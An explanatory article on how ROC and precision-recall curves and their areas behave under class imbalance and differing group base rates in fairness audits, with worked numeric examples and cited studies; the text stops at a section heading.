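# Precision-Recall and ROC Curves in Fairness Audits of Classifiers on Imbalanced Data

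## What ROC and precision-recall curves measure

Here, a classifier is a model that gives each person a score. A higher score means the person is more likely to belong to a class of interest, such as borrowers who will repay or patients whose kidneys will fail. Members of that class are called positives and everyone else negatives, whether the outcome is good or bad. For a model that predicts reoffending, a parolee who commits a new crime is a positive.

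Two charts are standard for judging such scores. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve comes from signal detection theory and has long been common in medical diagnostics. The precision-recall curve keeps one of its axes and replaces the other, which changes how it responds to the base rate (the share of a population or group that is truly positive). Under a condition explained below, the base rate has no effect on the ROC curve but a large effect on the precision-recall curve. In many practical problems one class, usually the positive one, is much rarer than the other (class imbalance). Base rates also often differ between groups of people, so an auditor comparing groups can get opposite impressions from the two charts.

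### One threshold, four counts

Hypothetical group A has 10,000 people and a base rate of 20%, which makes 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives. A classifier scores everyone and flags each person whose score is above a threshold, here about 1.64. It flags 1,600 of the positives and 400 of the negatives. The confusion matrix is a table of four counts that groups people by their true class and whether they were flagged.

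| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 1,600 (true positives) | 400 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Truly negative | 400 (false positives) | 7,600 (true negatives) | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags (1,600 out of 2,000, or 0.80). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it flags (400 out of 8,000, or 0.05). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are actually positive (1,600 out of 2,000, or 0.80). Recall and precision are equal here only because the classifier flags as many people as there are actual positives.

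Recall is calculated only from actual positives and the false positive rate (FPR) only from actual negatives, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. Precision does depend on it, because its denominator includes both true positives and false positives.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, also combines results on positives and negatives, so it is a poor guide when positives are rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), gives the example of a rule that never flags anybody, which has an accuracy of 0.990 on a test set with 1% positives.

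### Moving the threshold

A single threshold gives one combination of recall, FPR and precision, called an operating point. Drawing a curve requires the scores themselves. In the example, the negatives' scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), and the positives' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.49. Lowering the threshold from the middle of the positives' scores gives the following results, with counts rounded to the nearest ten.

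| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| 1.64 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.84 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| none (everybody flagged) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The ROC curve plots recall (vertical) against FPR (horizontal), with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags no one, and rises to the top right, where it flags everyone. A good classifier's curve first rises steeply along the left edge, because the highest scores belong almost entirely to positives.

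The precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical) against recall (horizontal) for the same thresholds. At its right-hand end everyone is flagged, so recall is 1 and precision equals the base rate, which is 0.20 in group A. At its left-hand end nobody is flagged, so precision is zero divided by zero. Sameni (2025) shows in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that, as the curve nears this end, precision approaches the probability that a person with an extremely high score is truly positive. This limit can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the base rate and the tails of the two score distributions, and in group A it is 1.

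### The area under each curve

People often want one number instead of a curve, and the usual choice is the area underneath.

For the ROC curve, this area (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The area can be divided into thin vertical strips, one for each negative. As the threshold falls past a negative's score, the curve moves one step to the right, and its height there is the share of positives who score higher than that negative. Adding up the strips therefore gives the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Group A has 16 million positive-negative pairs. For normally distributed scores, Sameni gives a closed formula for the AUROC, which is the standard normal distribution function evaluated at the distance between the two means divided by the square root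 of the summed variances. In the example, that value is 2.49/√2 = 1.76, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually estimated by average precision. To compute it, one ranks the examples from highest to lowest score, calculates the precision at each positive's rank, and averages those values over all the positives. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same definition. In group A, average precision is about 0.89.

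A small example shows how AUROC and average precision differ. If five people, ranked from highest to lowest score, are positive, negative, negative, positive, negative, there are six positive-negative pairs. The first positive ranks above all three negatives and the second ranks above one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Precision is 1/1 at the first positive and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75.

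Adding an identical copy of each negative next to the original leaves the AUROC at 0.67 (8/12). But the second positive moves from fourth place to sixth, where precision is 2/6, so average precision drops to 0.67. The classifier still ranks people the same way, and average precision drops only because negatives are more common.

### Where the base rate enters

The general rule follows from the counts. Call the base rate b and take a population of n people. It has b·n positives, of whom the classifier flags b·n·recall, and (1 − b)·n negatives, of whom it flags (1 − b)·n·FPR. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and n cancels:

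precision = b·recall / (b·recall + (1 − b)·FPR)

For group A at the threshold of 1.64, b·recall is 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 and (1 − b)·FPR is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so precision is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, as the counts gave. Sameni, who derives the formula from Bayes' rule, also writes it in a form that is easier to reason with:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − b)/b) · (FPR/recall))

The factor (1 − b)/b is the number of negatives per positive. It is 4 in group A, and it would be 99 at a base rate of 1%. The rarer the positives, the more a given FPR lowers precision. In one scenario of Baygin and colleagues, recall stays at 0.80 and the FPR at 0.10 while the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008.

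The formula also settles what a useless classifier would score. If scores have nothing to do with the truth, any threshold flags the same share of positives as of negatives, so recall equals FPR. The ROC curve is then the diagonal and its area is 0.5, whatever the base rate. Put recall = FPR into the formula and precision comes out as b at every threshold, so the precision-recall curve is a flat line at the height of the base rate. An average precision of 0.30 would be poor in a population where half the people are positive and far better than guessing where 2% are. (In small samples the average precision of a random ranking is a little above the base rate. With one positive and one negative there are two possible orders, with average precisions of 1 and 0.5, and the mean is 0.75 even though the base rate is 0.5.)

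Baygin and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows both facts. They drew 100 positive scores from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 and 100 negative scores from one centred on 0, which gave them a balanced test set. For a second set, they kept the same positives and included every negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate to 1% without changing the shape of either distribution.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
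|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Average precision | 0.884 | 0.354 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | 0.512 | 0.011 |

The two ROC curves are identical. Average precision falls by more than half, to 0.354, but that is still over thirty times what a random ranking would get, so the classifier remains informative. Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours is more useful when positives are rare.

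### The condition

Copying the negatives is an artificial way to change a base rate, and it works as a demonstration because it leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. Real changes in base rate don't guarantee this. Recall at a given threshold depends only on the score distribution of the positives, and the FPR only on that of the negatives, so the ROC curve is guaranteed to stay the same only if both distributions do.

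For audits, the condition has to hold within each group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital with a disease model trained on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another. They prove that if the distribution of the model's inputs is unchanged among sick people in each group, and among healthy people in each group, then each group's recall and FPR at every threshold stay the same, and so does its AUROC. Precision in the affected group changes, by the formula above. The result holds even if the two groups have different ROC curves.

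It is plausible that the score distributions of positives and negatives stay fixed when exposure to a disease rises and the disease itself stays the same. They do not stay fixed if, for example, the base rate rises because doctors begin to test earlier. The positives then include many mild cases, which tend to score lower, so recall drops. Baygin and colleagues caution, in discussing their own simulation, that score distributions in real data rarely remain fixed when the base rate changes, since the mix of cases and the way of measuring them may change too. The AUROC's independence from the base rate is therefore a mathematical fact about a particular kind of change, and it does not imply that an AUROC measured in one hospital will hold in another.

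### What a fairness audit compares

A fairness audit tests whether a classifier's errors or benefits differ across groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending. An auditor may want to find demographic groups with unacceptably high false positive rates, or to certify that no such group exists. Both tasks require a standard for equal treatment, and three are in common use.

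*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt et al., 2016) introduced the term equalized odds for equal recall and equal FPR across groups. Among people with the same true label, the chance of being flagged must not depend on group. On a ROC chart, all groups must therefore be at the same point. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal recall.

Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people be truly positive in each group, so that a flag is equally good evidence about anyone who gets one.

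Calibration by group concerns the scores and needs no threshold. It applies when scores are meant as probabilities. Among people in a group who get a score of 0.3, for example, 30% should be positive, and the same should hold for every score and group. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, distinguish this from a looser requirement that many authors simply call calibration. Under the looser requirement, people with the same score must have the same chance of being positive in every group, but that chance need not equal the score.

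The paper's worked example is a lender with two groups of applicants, orange and blue, where the positives are people who would repay. The model approves 28 of 40 good borrowers and 8 of 20 bad ones in the orange group, and 8 of 20 good borrowers and 4 of 20 bad ones in the blue group. Recall is 0.70 for orange and 0.40 for blue, the FPR is 0.40 and 0.20 (the paper's text swaps these two), and precision is 0.78 and 0.67. The model fails both standards that use a threshold. Calibration cannot be checked from these counts because they record decisions, not scores.

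The two curves don't measure calibration either. Both depend only on how the scores rank people, so even large changes to the scores leave the curves the same if the ranking is preserved. Baygin and colleagues made such changes with 5,000 simulated cases, producing one well-calibrated set of probabilities, one that was too moderate and one that was too extreme. All three had an AUROC of 0.825.

To check the third standard, an auditor has to compare predicted with observed risk directly. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (December 2025) did so for Black and White patients with a calibration chart and a calibration error for each group, and compared recall, FPR and precision separately.

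## Which curve to use when positive cases are rare

When positives are rare, some differences between classifiers are easy to see on a precision-recall chart and nearly invisible on a ROC chart. Many textbooks and papers are therefore partly right to recommend the precision-recall curve over the ROC curve in this case. It doesn't follow that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better single number for judging a model, though people often confuse the two claims.

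### The argument for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich (2006) argued in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that when negatives are abundant, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but sharply lowers precision. Most later writers repeat this argument.

Suppose a dataset has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier flags 16 of the positives and 20 of the negatives, so its FPR is 0.01 and its precision is 16/36, or 0.44. Another flags the same 16 positives and 60 of the negatives, so its FPR is 0.03 and its precision is 16/76, or 0.21. The second classifier gives whoever follows up on the flagged cases three times as many false alarms, but its point on the ROC chart is further to the right by only 2% of the chart's width.

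Davis and Goadrich showed the same effect with two cancer detection algorithms trained on a highly imbalanced dataset. On the ROC chart, both curves ran close to the ideal top left corner and looked about equally good. On the precision-recall chart, both were far from ideal, and one was clearly better.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the case with an even smaller example. A classifier has a recall of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, it flags 6 positives and 4 negatives, so its precision is 0.60. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, it flags 3 positives and 6 negatives, so its precision is 0.33. Accuracy is 0.6 both times. Saito and Rehmsmeier think ROC plots mislead because people misread specificity, which is one minus the FPR. People can easily take a high specificity to mean that most flags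 are right, which can be badly wrong when positives are rare. A precision of 0.33 is much harder to misread because it means that a third of the flags are right.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also argued that a precision-recall plot accurately predicts how a classifier will perform in future, but this holds only if positives are as common then as they were in the test data. They say that test data should ideally match the population in this respect, but concede that the population's base rate is usually unknown.

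### The same points but different areas

For a given dataset, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that each point on one corresponds to exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. This is because, with the numbers of positives and negatives fixed, recall and FPR determine all four counts in the confusion matrix, and so do recall and precision.

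They also proved that, on a fixed dataset, one classifier's curve dominates another's on the ROC chart exactly when it does so on the precision-recall chart. One curve dominates another if it lies above or level with it everywhere. At equal recall, the two classifiers flag the same number of true positives, so the one with the lower FPR has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision. The argument also works in reverse.

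If one classifier is better than another everywhere on either the ROC or the precision-recall chart, it is also better everywhere on the other chart. However, this theorem compares two classifiers on one dataset, while a fairness audit usually compares one classifier on two groups. If the groups' base rates differ, the theorem does not apply.

When two curves cross, neither dominates, and AUROC and AUPRC can rank them differently. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which curve II has the higher AUROC (0.875 versus 0.813 for curve I) but a much lower AUPRC (0.038 versus 0.514).

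Two simple rankings come close to these figures. Ranking I has 10 of the positives at the top and the other 10 spread evenly through the first 1,500 negatives. Ranking II has all 20 positives spread evenly through the first 500 negatives.

| | Ranking I | Ranking II |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Positives among the first 10 people | 10 | fewer than 1 on average |
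| People to flag in order to find all 20 positives | about 1,500 | about 500 |

Ranking I is far better if there is only enough money to investigate 10 people. If missing a single positive would be a disaster, ranking II is better because it finds them all with a third as many flags. Both areas are valid, but they summarise different parts of the ranking, and which part matters depends on what people will do with the scores.

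Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derived a formula for the highest and lowest possible AUPRC at a given AUROC. They found that AUPRC can vary a lot even when AUROC is high, so a good AUROC does not guarantee a good AUPRC on imbalanced data.

AUROC and AUPRC also disagree on real data. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting which pairs of nodes in a network are connected, where true links are much rarer than non-links. With ten non-links for every link in the test set, the two measures ranked the methods quite differently on several networks.

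### Two classifiers with the same AUROC

Saito and Rehmsmeier's main evidence came from simulations, including a pair of classifiers that differ in early retrieval, their term for performance among the highest-scoring cases. In the classifier with good early retrieval, positives' scores are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and negatives' scores cluster near 0 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4). In the one with poor early retrieval, negatives' scores are uniform and positives' scores cluster near 1 (a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1).

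Both classifiers have an AUROC of exactly 0.80. Recall on the ROC curve is FPR^(1/4) for the first and 1 − (1 − FPR)^4 for the second. The other figures in this table follow from these formulas, with precision calculated for 99 negatives per positive.

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall when FPR is 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Precision at that point | 0.24 | 0.04 |
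| FPR needed for a recall of 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The first classifier is much better for someone who will act on a short list, and only AUPRC distinguishes the two. But the last row shows that the second classifier is better for someone who needs to find 90% of the positives, because it flags far fewer negatives at that recall. Choosing the first classifier for its AUPRC would be a mistake in that case.

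### The case for keeping the ROC curve

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, rejected the idea that class imbalance inflates AUROC. They simulated three classifiers, drawing negatives' scores from a standard normal distribution and positives' scores from the same distribution shifted up by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Every dataset had 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and they ran each simulation 1,000 times.

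Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios (Sameni's formula gives about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 for the three classifiers). AUROC ranked the classifiers in the same order at every ratio, so there was no sign that it loses information about the positives as they become rarer. AUPRC changed drastically with the ratio, as average precision did in Baygin and colleagues' simulation.

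Saito and Rehmsmeier had seen the same pattern in their simulations and concluded that the ROC plot conceals poor performance, since it stays the same when precision falls sharply. Richardson and colleagues disagree. At one point on the ROC curve of a simulated classifier, precision was 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Anyone who knows the recall, the FPR and the base rate can calculate both figures, so the ROC curve does not conceal poor performance. It describes the classifier itself, while precision also depends on the population the classifier is applied to.

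Richardson and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but Davis and Goadrich's point still partly holds because a person has to be able to read the chart. With 99 negatives per positive and a recall of 0.80, precision is 0.45 if the FPR is 0.01 and 0.89 if it is 0.001. On a standard ROC chart, those two points are less than 1% of the chart's width apart, so readers won't see the difference in precision even though the chart contains the information.

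Their paper also explains that some researchers did find that AUROC rises with imbalance because of which negatives they added. Take the earlier ranking of five people (positive, negative, negative, positive, negative), which has an AUROC of 0.67 and an average precision of 0.75. Adding three easy negatives that score below every positive raises the AUROC to 10/12, or 0.83, and leaves average precision at 0.75. Copying every negative instead leaves AUROC unchanged and lowers average precision.

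Richardson and colleagues demonstrated both effects on real data. The task was to predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target, and about 27% of the cases were positive. When they sampled negatives at random to change the ratio, AUROC held steady but AUPRC changed. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC did not change. They suggest the second effect occurred in some studies that predict where a species lives. Those studies made positives rarer by enlarging the map, which mostly adds places where the species obviously could not live.

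An auditor has to check where the negatives came from, because a test set full of obvious negatives raises AUROC. If one group's negatives are healthy volunteers and another group's are patients with similar symptoms, the first group may well have the higher AUROC for reasons unrelated to how the classifier treats the two groups.

### Limiting the ROC curve to its useful part

For people who care about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial AUROC. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to some maximum m, and they use m = 0.1. The raw area is hard to interpret, so they rescale it to make random scores come out at 0.5 and perfect ones at 1:

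scaled partial AUROC = ½ · (1 + (area − m²/2) / (m − m²/2))

Random scores would get an area of m²/2, and perfect scores would get an area of m. For the two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.80, the scaled partial AUROC is 0.71 for the one with good early retrieval and 0.57 for the one with poor early retrieval. It separates them as AUPRC does, but unlike AUPRC it doesn't depend on the base rate.

In the antibody data, a specialised model had an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.87 for a simple baseline, a gap of 0.02. The gap in AUPRC was 0.09 (0.74 against 0.65). The AUROC gap was no bigger after Richardson and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling the negatives, which suggests that imbalance was not why it was smaller than the AUPRC gap. The gap in partial AUROC was 0.07.

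The difficulty is choosing m, the highest FPR included in the partial AUROC. Richardson and colleagues follow their field's convention of 0.1 and advise changing m only by factors of ten so that results stay comparable. But an FPR of 0.1 is very high when positives are rare. With 99 negatives per positive, precision at that FPR is at most about 0.09, even if the classifier finds every positive. In their own example, a researcher can test only 100 of 100,000 candidate antibodies. If nearly all the candidates are negatives, an FPR of 0.1 means about 10,000 false positives, 100 times as many candidates as the researcher can test. Most of the partial AUROC would then come from candidates that will never be tested, and an m of 0.001 would fit the problem better. A sensible m therefore depends on the base rate as well as on how many flagged cases can be tested.

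### How much each mistake counts

A pair of formulas shows exactly how the two areas differ. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn, and note the FPR and the share of all people flagged. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) · average of (FPR / share flagged)

Both averages are taken over the positives, and b is the base rate. The second formula holds because flagged negatives make up (1 − b) · FPR of the population. Dividing this by the share of the population that is flagged gives the fraction of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

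The five-person ranking can serve as a check. The FPR is 0 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 1/3 and the AUROC is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The shares of people flagged at those points are 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing each FPR by the share flagged gives 0 and 0.83, which average 0.42. Multiplying that average by 0.6, the share of negatives, gives 0.25, so the average precision is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, as before.

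The AUPRC formula comes from an analysis that Richardson and colleagues discuss and that appeared while their paper was under review. It shows that both measures are averages of the FPR over the positives. AUROC gives the FPR the same weight everywhere, whereas AUPRC divides it by the share of people flagged, so false positives near the top of the list count for more. In group A, 10.5% of people score above 2.49 and 35% score above 0.84, so AUPRC multiplies the FPR by about 9.5 at the higher threshold and 2.9 at the lower one.

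This undermines a common justification for AUPRC, that it focuses on the rare class. AUPRC focuses on the top of the ranking, whether positives are rare or common. Focusing on the top is the same as focusing on the rare class only if the top of the ranking is the part that matters.

The same analysis includes a theorem about correcting mistakes in a ranking, where a mistake is a negative immediately above a positive and correcting it means swapping the two. According to the theorem, every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, and swaps higher in the ranking always raise AUPRC by more. The first claim is correct, since each swap puts exactly one more positive-negative pair in the right order. The second is true of most rankings in practice, but not all.

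Say the negative is at rank r and the positive at rank r + 1, and that k of the P positives are at or above rank r + 1. Before the swap, precision at that positive is k/(r + 1). Afterwards it is k/r. Nothing changes at any other positive, so the gain in average precision is:

k / (P · r · (r + 1))

Going down the list increases both r, which shrinks the gain, and k, which raises it. A ranking of 10 negatives, 20 positives, 1 negative and 1 positive, in that order, has two pairs to correct. For the upper pair, r is 10 and k is 1, so the gain is 1/2,310, or 0.0004. For the lower pair, r is 31 and k is 21, so the gain is 1/992, or 0.0010, more than twice as much. The published proof uses a slightly different version of precision, which counts only people scored strictly above the positive. The theorem still fails under this version, because the upper correction gains nothing.

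This ranking is far worse than random, but the lower correction can also raise average precision more than the upper one when the classifier is excellent. For example, suppose a classifier ranks 4 negatives first, followed by 3 positives, 1 negative, 1 positive and then 991 negatives. Its AUROC is 0.996. The upper correction raises average precision by 0.0125 and the lower one by 0.0139.

The formula also shows when the theorem holds. The gain equals the precision at the positive before the swap, divided by P · r. If precision decreases down the list, both it and 1/(P · r) shrink, so the higher correction must gain more. With calibrated scores and a large population, precision never rises as the threshold falls, so exceptions need a small sample or a cluster of negatives at the very top. Rare-event data can easily have both. For example, Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection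 at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, looked for a rare heart-rhythm abnormality in electrocardiograms and found that some apparent false positives were recordings that the source database had coded as showing signs of the condition. The ordering is therefore best treated as a strong tendency.

### How the advice spread

Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to use precision-recall curves back to a remark in Davis and Goadrich's introduction that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view when classes are very unequal. Davis and Goadrich supported the remark with the intuition about false positives and two example charts. Textbooks, review articles and the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, have since cited their paper.

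The analysis behind the weighting formula also includes a literature review of more than 1.5 million papers. The reviewers found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argued for looking at precision-recall curves but never said that the area under one should replace AUROC. The reviewers used language models for part of the screening and then read the remaining papers themselves, so they may have missed some cases.

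A poorly cited claim can still be true. The stronger objection is that calling AUROC "optimistic" describes how people read its value, and that doesn't affect which model scores higher. An AUROC of 0.95 means the same thing at any base rate. If someone takes it to mean that 95% of flags are right, reporting precision as well would correct that, but the misreading isn't a reason to choose models by AUPRC.

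### Examples from 2026

Recent work suggests that researchers increasingly report both kinds of measure. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that AUROC favours neither class because it is built on rates, but doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors.

Only 142 of Altman's 66,951 recordings were positive. He selected models by average precision, because a screening tool depends on the top of the ranking, and also reported AUROC. On the final test set, which had 14 positives among 6,713 recordings, average precision was 0.595 and AUROC was 0.950. Random scores would get an average precision of about 0.002, and Altman points out that a perfect ranking would get 1.0 however rare the positives were. He also warns against comparing average precision between his two source databases, because the condition is twice as common in one as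 in the other.

In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) used data on 17,018 people in hospital with COVID-19 to predict who would need kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. About 9.5% did. The model's AUROC was 0.927, but its precision was 0.527 and its recall 0.356. Out of 10,000 patients, 950 would need the treatment, and the model would flag about 640 people, some 340 of them correctly. Ventura and colleagues conclude that AUROC alone is not enough to evaluate a model like this, which seems right. However, that recall is for one particular threshold. A lower threshold would find more of the patients who need treatment but raise more false alarms, and the study's precision and recall figures aren't enough to judge whether that would be worthwhile.

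*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports the results of RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer and precancerous changes (neoplasia) in images from people with Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that increases the risk of cancer. Eleven teams submitted final entries. The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, or about 7 to 1, but the organisers expect a ratio closer to 100 to 1 in real surveillance. To match that, they kept all the normal images and drew a small random sample of the positive ones, repeating this 1,000 times. They ranked the teams by precision at the threshold that finds 90% of the neoplasia images, because a system that misses cancers is of little use to a clinic.

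| | Full test set (7 to 1) | Resampled (100 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best precision at 90% recall | team IMSY, 0.320 | team IMSY, 0.035 |
| Best AUPRC | team IMSY, 0.822 | team UT, 0.532 |

IMSY won with an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, but its precision fell by a factor of nine, to 0.035, when positives were as rare as they are in practice. At that precision, the system raises about 28 false alarms for every neoplasia image it finds. No team's precision exceeded 0.04 under these conditions. Someone who saw only the AUROC, or only the precision on the full test set, would have thought the system performed much better in practice than it does.

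The AUPRC results give reason to doubt that AUPRC is the natural choice when positives are rare. Changing the base rate changed which team came first by AUPRC. At the realistic ratio, UT came first by AUPRC in 58% of the resampled test sets, while IMSY came first in about 60% of them both by AUROC and by precision at 90% recall, the measure that the organisers had chosen for clinical reasons. These majorities are modest, so the differences between the top two teams were small. The disagreement still makes sense, because AUPRC gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and finding 90% of cancers means going a long way down it.

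### Which to use

Precision at the expected base rate should come first if the use is known and each flag burdens either the person who investigates it or the person flagged, as when a parole board turns somebody down. Precision has to be measured at the point where the classifier will operate, so a clinic that must find 90% of cancers should look at precision at 90% recall, and an investigator who can check 100 cases should look at precision among the 100 highest-ranked cases. A precision-recall curve is a good way to compare these operating points. AUPRC is a reasonable summary only if the top of the ranking matters most and every model is evaluated at the same base rate.

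If the classifier's intended use is unknown, or the comparison is between populations with different base rates, the ROC curve is the better starting point. AUPRC would make the classifier look worse for the group with the lower base rate, even if the scores separated positives from negatives equally well in both groups. Choosing a model by its AUPRC over the whole population also tends to favour improvements in the group with the higher base rate.

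Most fairness audits call for both curves. For each group, ROC curves help show whether the scores separate positive from negative cases as well as they do in other groups, and precision-recall curves show how often a flag is correct.

If the score distributions within each class can be expected to stay the same, an auditor can use the formula for precision to convert a single ROC point to any base rate, even one that differs from the test set's. In RARE25, IMSY's precision of 0.320 at 90% recall implies an FPR of about 0.27. At 100 normal images per positive, the formula then gives a precision of 0.033, close to the 0.035 that the organisers found by resampling. If the true base rate could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, precision would be between 0.017 and 0.064. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one figure from a test set whose base rate depends on how the images happened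 to be collected.

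## Preparing test data and drawing the curves

Precision depends on the base rate, so precision measured on a test set is wrong for any population with a different base rate. An auditor therefore has to find out how the test set was put together before comparing groups.

How people select cases can greatly change the base rate. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's own service had moderated.

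### Balanced and enriched test sets

When positives are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so people who build test sets often enrich them with extra positives or balance them so that the classes are equal in size. This changes precision, because precision depends on the share of positives. Suppose the earlier example also has a group B of 10,000 people, with a base rate of 2% and the same score distributions for positives and negatives as group A. At the threshold of 1.64, the classifier flags 160 of B's 200 positives and 490 of its 9,800 negatives, so precision is 160/650, or 0.25, compared with 0.80 in group A.

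| Make-up of the test set | Recall and FPR in both groups | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real base rates (20% and 2%) | 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 11% positives in each group | 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50% positives in each group | 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The ROC curves are the same in all three rows if the extra positives are a random sample of each group's positives. In the balanced set, precision is too high for both groups and the gap between them disappears. An auditor would conclude that a flag is excellent evidence in either group, even though three out of four flags in group B are false alarms.

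The error in the middle row is easier to miss. The two groups together have 2,200 positives among 20,000 people, so the test set has the same overall base rate as the population (11%). Its overall precision is also correct (0.66). But the base rate within each group is wrong, so the gap disappears here too. The auditor has to check each group's base rate separately.

Real base rates can differ this much. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. Hateful tweets made up 1.7% of the Indian sample and 0.2% of the Kenyan one. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, which shows why people enrich test sets.

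### A safety classifier on a benchmark and on live traffic

HerBERT-PL-Guard is a classifier that flags harmful Polish text, such as requests for help with a crime. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested it on 1,725 prompts, of which 43.7% were harmful. Its FPR was 0.070 and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.816. These figures imply a recall of about 0.75 and a precision of about 0.89.

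In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran the same classifier on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that people had sent to Polish language models. It flagged 206, and only 65 of those were harmful, so precision was 0.32.

How much of that fall comes from the base rate? The precision formula has a convenient form in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

odds of precision = odds of the base rate × (recall / FPR)

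The odds of precision equal the odds of the base rate times recall/FPR, and only the first factor changes with the base rate. On the benchmark, recall/FPR is 0.75/0.070, or about 10.7. The exact base rate among the 3,000 live prompts is unknown because Wróbel and colleagues labelled only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. But if recall was still 0.75, the 65 harmful prompts that HerBERT-PL-Guard caught imply about 87 in total, or 2.9%. The odds of that base rate are 0.030, so the odds of precision are 0.030 × 10.7 = 0.32, which makes precision 0.24.

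The change in base rate is enough to explain the whole fall in precision. The measured precision was slightly higher than the formula predicts, probably because ordinary harmless prompts are easier to recognise than the harmless prompts in the benchmark. False alarms made up 4.7% of all live prompts, compared with 7.0% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

The base rate does not fully explain the difference between these two tests. Bielik Guard, the classifier that Wróbel and colleagues built, had a precision of 0.78 on the live prompts, far better than HerBERT-PL-Guard. On the benchmark, its F1 was only 0.475, and its figures there imply a precision of about 0.61, against 0.89 for HerBERT-PL-Guard. A change in base rate multiplies the odds that a flagged prompt is harmful by the same factor for both classifiers, so it cannot reverse their order. The tests also differed in other ways. Górski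 and colleagues ran Bielik Guard at thresholds they had fitted themselves, and the benchmark's labels follow the list of harms that HerBERT-PL-Guard had learned, whereas Wróbel and colleagues judged each classifier by its own list.

### Recomputing precision for the real base rate

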